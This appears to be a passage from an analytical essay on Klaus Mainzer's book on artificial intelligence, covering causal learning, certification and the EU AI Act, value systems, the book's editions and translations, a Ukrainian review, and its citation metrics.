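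In the 2025 essay, Mainzer defines causal learning as deriving a model of causes from observations and measurements, and also from interventions such as experiments. It requires further assumptions about the laws of the field, since the same data may fit several models. He connects this with an eighteenth-century dispute between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that people merely associate events they often experience together, such as lightning and thunder. Kant replied that reason can propose causal laws and test them by experiment. Mainzer sides with Kant, but he admitted in 2019 that much research was needed before software could find a causal model in biochemical data and use it to justify a diagnosis.

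The lecture slides apply the method to self-driving cars. Engineers record how a car behaves, and causal learning turns the recordings into a model of that behaviour. They also translate the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into formal logic. A proof assistant then checks whether the convention's rules follow from the model.

This would be a real improvement over just watching the car, but the proof applies only to the model. If the recordings lack a rare situation, the model may be wrong there, which is the same problem that testing has. The convention also expects drivers to exercise due and proper care, which is about as hard to formalise as a pedestrian's behaviour.

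Mainzer also moves between causes in the world, as in the tumour example, and causes inside the program, as in the question of why a car braked. A network could correctly predict which drugs shrink tumours even if no one could tell why it made a particular prediction. Causal learning alone therefore doesn't show how a network reaches its results.

Hybrid AI divides the work more practically. According to TUM, Mainzer and Kahle (2022) argue in their book for combining the rules of the old expert systems with today's statistical learning to use the strengths of both. In a car, a trained network could estimate the probability that a person is ahead, and a written rule could require braking whenever the estimate exceeds 5%. Engineers can verify the rule and test the network. But if the network estimates only a 1% probability when a pedestrian is there, the car will not brake, even though the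 rule works correctly. Mainzer's 2025 essay uses "hybrid AI" differently, to mean a combination of digital, analogue and quantum computing.

### Certification and its critics

Certification uses such evidence as a basis for permission or trust. The think tank interface explains in *Vertrauenswürdige KI durch Standards?* that standards specify the requirements for a product, while certification can ensure that the product meets them. Mainzer sometimes uses the term more narrowly, calling a program certified if someone can verify it against a given specification. But in his 2020 chapter he wants AI devices to meet safety standards similar to the German DIN and international ISO norms for other technical equipment. A certificate for a car could then combine a proof about the speed limiter with test results for the cameras.

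Mainzer argues that certification is "no killer of innovation" and gives AI programs a chance to become better and more sustainable. His reason, given in the Munich talk, is that ethics can be an incentive for the innovation people want. This is convincing where buyers can't judge quality themselves. A hospital can hardly tell a reliable diagnostic program from a poor one, so a trustworthy certificate helps the maker of the better program sell it. But certification takes time and money, which large companies can spare more easily than small ones. Mainzer grants that practitioners may find his combination of causal learning and formal proof laborious and ambitious. The combination makes most sense for systems that can injure people.

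Mainzer worked on such standards himself. DIN's *Normungsroadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), a presentation by the German standards institute, lists him among the twenty members of the steering group for its AI roadmap. Ten of them came from companies or business associations, including Microsoft, IBM, Siemens and Bosch. Their involvement brings in technical knowledge, but it also affects whose purposes the requirements reflect. As interface notes, companies generally drive technical standardisation.

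Human values are harder to specify than number formats. Suppose a program allocates donor hearts. Patient A will live for a year without a transplant and would gain twenty years from one. Patient B will die within a week without one and would gain five years. The heart goes to A if the rule is to maximise years of life, but to B if the rule is to help the most urgent case first. Engineers could formalise either rule and prove that the program follows it. Mainzer calls human dignity the highest "axiom" of parliamentary democracy, but nobody can derive the right rule from it like a theorem, so people have to argue about the rule and decide.

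General systems are also harder to certify. A speed limiter has one task, whereas the same chatbot may write poems, advise a patient or operate a company's software. Its behaviour changes with its instructions, tools and users, so good test results in one setting are weak evidence of how it will behave in another. A certificate would have to cover a particular use, and the maker may not know all the uses when it releases the system.

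These objections give reason to doubt that an AI can be certified as safe in every respect, but partial guarantees can still prevent a lot of harm. No proof can ensure that a car recognises every pedestrian, but a reliable limiter can keep it at 30 km/h near a school. If the car then hits someone it failed to recognise, the impact has just over a third of the energy it would have at 50 km/h, because the energy grows with the square of the speed.

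In addition to certificates, Mainzer says it is crucial to strengthen human judgement so that algorithms and data do not get out of control. In high-speed trading, people have to exercise this judgement beforehand, because nobody can review a decision made in a millisecond. They can limit how much a program may trade and decide who answers for its losses.

### The contest of value systems

A purpose that one society considers a service may look like oppression to another. In the preface to the second edition, Mainzer calls AI a key technology that will decide the global contest between social systems, and asks how people can assert their individual liberties in a world of AI. He writes that Europe will have to position itself through its moral values as well as its technology.

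In the Munich talk, Mainzer contrasts three approaches. Silicon Valley companies ultimately want a successful business model. China wants powerful computers and AI for its social score, which the state would use to collect data on all citizens and rate them centrally. Its highest values are collective harmony and state security, which he considers quite compatible with the Confucian tradition. Europe has inherited human rights from the French Revolution and should shape its way of life by its own standards. According to TUM, he adds in his 2023 book on innovation that Europe should distinguish itself by democratic legal certainty.

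This picture is too simple in places. By the early 2020s, China had blacklists (for example, of people who ignored court judgments), records on companies and local trials of point systems, but no single national score for all citizens. A blacklist doesn't require a supercomputer, so the threat to liberty depends less on powerful AI than Mainzer suggests. European values don't automatically protect liberty either. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring program when checking for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused thousands of families, many with immigrant backgrounds. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

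### Certification in practice

The European Union has since put part of Mainzer's programme into law. Its AI Act of 2024 bans social scoring by states or companies if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. This ban has applied since February 2025. The Act also requires a conformity assessment before a provider puts a high-risk system, such as a program that selects job applicants, on the market. The provider has to show that it has managed the risks, documented the system and made human oversight possible.

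For most of these uses, the provider does the assessment itself. Outside bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already needed their approval. The Act requires tests and documents, but not the formal proofs Mainzer favours. Separate rules for large general-purpose models require providers to evaluate the model and reduce serious risks, but don't require a conformity assessment. These rules fall short of Mainzer's call in the Munich talk to certify AI programs before anyone "lets them loose on humanity".

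The original law required most high-risk systems to comply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties because the technical standards were not ready. They would apply no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Like the engineers with the pedestrian, companies could not show that they met requirements that nobody had yet written in detail.

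## How was the book revised and received?

Mainzer wrote the chapters on safety and responsibility for the second edition, along with a section on quantum computers. In the preface, dated August 2018, he explains that quantum computing had become a foreseeable technology and that safety and responsibility were becoming more prominent alongside innovation. Springer released the e-book that December and the printed book in January 2019.

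### From ten chapters to twelve

The book grew from 239 to 291 pages, with most of the new text at the end. In the first eight chapters, every section starts on the same page as in the first edition, including the one on neural networks, the technique behind much of the progress between the editions. The introduction is the same apart from a comma, so its preview of the chapters still stops at chapter 10, although two more now follow. The working definition of intelligence is also unchanged, and it predates the 2016 edition, since Mainzer refers readers to his 2003 introduction to AI.

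The later parts of the book changed more. The table gives approximate lengths in pages, without the reading lists:

| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-like computers | 14 | 15 |
| Natural and artificial intelligence | 11 | 10 |
| Quantum computers | – | 11 |
| Singularity and superintelligence | 10 | 11 |
| Technology design | 10 | 9 |
| Safety (new chapter) | – | 19 |
| Responsibility (new chapter) | – | 11 |

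Mainzer had finished the first edition before computers beat the best human players at Go and poker, but the second edition gives superintelligence hardly any more room. The difference is one page, which may be only a matter of layout, though he may have rewritten passages within the same space. He clearly added material on systems that already existed and on the institutions and states that use them. The first edition ends with superintelligence and technology design, while the second continues for another thirty pages and ends with the contest between value systems.

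Mainzer later wrote separate books on several of these subjects. TUM lists one on quantum computers (2020), in which he repeats the call for early technology design, and the books on the limits of AI, on innovation and on neuromorphic systems. No book on the list is mainly about superintelligence.

### The translations

The English translation of the second edition appeared in October 2019, but Springer gave it a 2020 copyright date, so some readers cite it under that year. In a new foreword, Mainzer calls the book a plea for the certification and verification of AI programs. The German prefaces contain no such sentence. He also writes that the wealth of nations will depend decisively on their power to innovate in AI. Later he writes that "statistical correlations cannot be replaced by causal explanations", but he evidently means that correlations cannot replace explanations, because he then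 demands that causal learning overcome statistical learning.

The English translation of the introduction is rough, and some of the errors affect the argument. In German, Mainzer writes that technology has overtaken *particular* human abilities. The translation omits "particular", so technology seems to have overtaken natural skills in general. Mainzer then adds that machines did not need consciousness for this, which the translation renders as "There was no such thing as 'consciousness' as necessary for humans". The English sentence makes no sense.

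The passage on the singularity also changed. In the German text, Mainzer reports that people in Silicon Valley believe they can predict the moment when AI will replace humans, and that there is already talk of a collective superintelligence. In the English text, people there believe in a singularity, and "we" are already talking about a collective superintelligence. This removes most of the distance Mainzer kept from the prediction, so the German text is the better source for his view of a takeover.

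A Chinese translation followed in 2022 from Tsinghua University Press in Beijing, according to TUM.

### The third edition

The third German edition came out in 2026, after chatbots had made AI familiar to almost everyone. According to the summary that TUM reprints, AI now goes beyond statistical optimisation of data and is beginning to explain and decide, simulate the energy efficiency of the human brain, and combine with quantum computing. The second edition's summary covered the questions of how safe AI algorithms are and how people can secure their individual liberties, and included a warning that nobody knows exactly what happens inside the black boxes. The new summary omits these questions, as well as the older question of whether AI will replace people. It still includes technology design, and ends with a promise to explain how people can shape AI so that it serves them.

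The claim that AI is beginning to explain its answers needs qualifying, because a program can give a plausible reason that did not cause its answer. For example, it might justify a diagnosis of pneumonia by pointing to a shadow on the lung when it had based the diagnosis on a mark on the X-ray that identifies the hospital. The second edition's demand for explanations concerned the actual causes of a program's answers.

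The eleven chapter headings that TUM lists for the third edition do not show whether Mainzer kept the chapters on safety and responsibility. None of the headings mentions either subject, but they probably come from an early plan that remained in the publisher's data. The library record for the first edition has the same eleven headings, including separate chapters on cars and factories, although the printed book had only ten chapters and covered both subjects in the one on infrastructures. A Dutch bookshop gives the same list in English for the translation, which has twelve chapters.

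In August 2026 the European Academy of Sciences and Arts, of which Mainzer is president, announced the book under an English title, *Artificial Intelligence – When do Machines take over?*, as "3rd edition 2026". But the e-book number in the announcement is that of the German edition, so the Academy seems to have translated only the title. Springer also counts the 2019 translation as the first English edition, so the next English edition would normally be the second.

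### A review from Lviv

In Ukraine, Maksym Staskiv reviewed the English translation in *Evolution of Artificial Intelligence on the Background of the Progress* (2021), a five-page piece in the journal *Humanitarian Vision*. Staskiv wrote the review at Lviv Polytechnic National University, where Oksana Onyshchuk, a philosophy lecturer, supervised and edited it.

Staskiv complains that many works on AI deal only with narrow, current problems, and that there is practically nothing on the subject in Ukrainian. He values Mainzer's book because it also covers the history and philosophy of AI. In his view, three questions connect the book's twelve chapters: what AI is, how people can further its evolution, and whether machines can be integrated into society. He finds the first answered mainly in chapters 1 and 2, the second in chapters 3 to 7, and the third in chapters 8 to 11. The conclusions are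 in the last chapter.

This overview of a crowded book is helpful, but it leaves out the question in the title. It places Chapter 10, where Mainzer discusses superintelligence, under the integration of robots. Whether a society can get used to robots in hotels is a separate question from whether machines could take over its decisions. Staskiv thinks Mainzer believes integration can work if people prepare for it thoroughly, since humans are social beings and replacing familiar staff with robots would have bad consequences.

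On the second question, Staskiv reports that AI advances mainly through research into the human brain. He calls evolutionary algorithms and simulated brains examples of AI made in the image of human beings. Mainzer describes both techniques at length, but his definition of intelligence deliberately avoids taking humans as the standard. Staskiv quotes this definition correctly, then partly overlooks it. He also repeats Mainzer's mistaken "if and only if" in the account of the Turing test.

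Staskiv calls the book logically consistent despite its mass of material, and says it will interest both specialists and people far removed from technology. He likes the diagrams and the chronological order, and notes that almost every chapter helps answer the question "What is AI?". He also describes the material as exceptionally clear, with no special formulas or calculations. That description is generous, since the third chapter spends nearly thirty pages on logic, two programming languages and automatic proofs.

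His own worries go beyond the book. People's data are already part of big data, and he wonders how far this will change the concepts of human freedom and will. He asks what will become of unemployment and poverty, and whether racism and discrimination by sex or age will disappear or increase. He writes that the common good is a fine thing, but that if people lose their personal dimension, the result could be global decline or even human extinction. He expects surprises from machines and possibly a new type of human being, perhaps in symbiosis with them. He thinks uncertainty about how life will change is already causing a crisis of identity, values and priorities.

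Staskiv also thinks that Europeans find it harder than Asians to accept robots in daily life, citing Japan, where robots work in hotels and present the news. Mainzer makes a similar remark in the story that opens his book. The narrator has to go to Tokyo and wants to ask his business partner not to book him into a robot hotel again, because in private life he is "old-fashioned" in a European way and prefers human attention.

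The review is weakest on superintelligence. Staskiv mentions it when describing the book's range, but omits Mainzer's main argument, that logic, mathematics and physics would limit superintelligence too. He cites no pages between 208, where the section on quantum computers begins, and 277, near the end of the last chapter, so he cites nothing from the ten pages on the singularity or from those on technology design and safety. He repeats the claim from the section on quantum computers that they reduce exponential computing times to manageable ones, without adding that this is true only of some problems.

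Where Staskiv does consider a loss of control, he relies on an idea of his own. He writes that all seems well as long as people control AI, but that nobody knows what will happen once machines have crossed an evolutionary Rubicon and can act consciously. Neither Mainzer's definition nor Good's intelligence explosion requires consciousness. A trading program can ruin a bank, and a machine can design better machines, without being conscious. People who wait for signs of consciousness before worrying about control might wait too long.

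### Accesses and citations

By 2024, Springer's page for Mainzer's second edition showed three very different measures: about 257,000 accesses, 49 citations and an Altmetric score of 3.

Accesses measure online use, so they exclude printed copies, and one person can account for many of them. If every reader had opened each of the twelve chapters once, and Springer had counted every chapter separately, 257,000 accesses would mean about 21,000 readers. Many of them probably came through universities. For the first edition alone, the library record lists more than two dozen libraries whose users can read the e-book without buying it. The access count shows that people used the book a lot, but not how much of it they read or whether it convinced them.

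Altmetric, a company that tracks online attention to research, lists 33 people who saved the English edition's second chapter, *A Short History of the AI*, in a reference manager. Nine gave no professional status, and 16 of the other 24 were students, from bachelor's to doctoral level. The readers' subjects include the social sciences, with six readers, and the arts and humanities, with three. The sample is tiny, but it fits an introductory book that people use for study.

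The 49 citations are a better sign of scholarly use than the accesses, though the number is small by comparison. A citation may be a detailed criticism or just a reference for a definition of AI, so the total doesn't show how many citing authors discuss superintelligence or whether any of them work on AI safety.

The Altmetric score is a weighted count of mentions in sources such as news sites, blogs and social media. A news story normally adds about 8 points and a blog post 5, so a score of 3 means Altmetric had found hardly any mentions. But Altmetric relies largely on links and identifiers, so it can easily miss a review in a printed German newspaper. TUM's list links to a *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* review of Mainzer's earlier book *Leben als Maschine?* (2010), but to no review of any edition of *Künstliche Intelligenz*.
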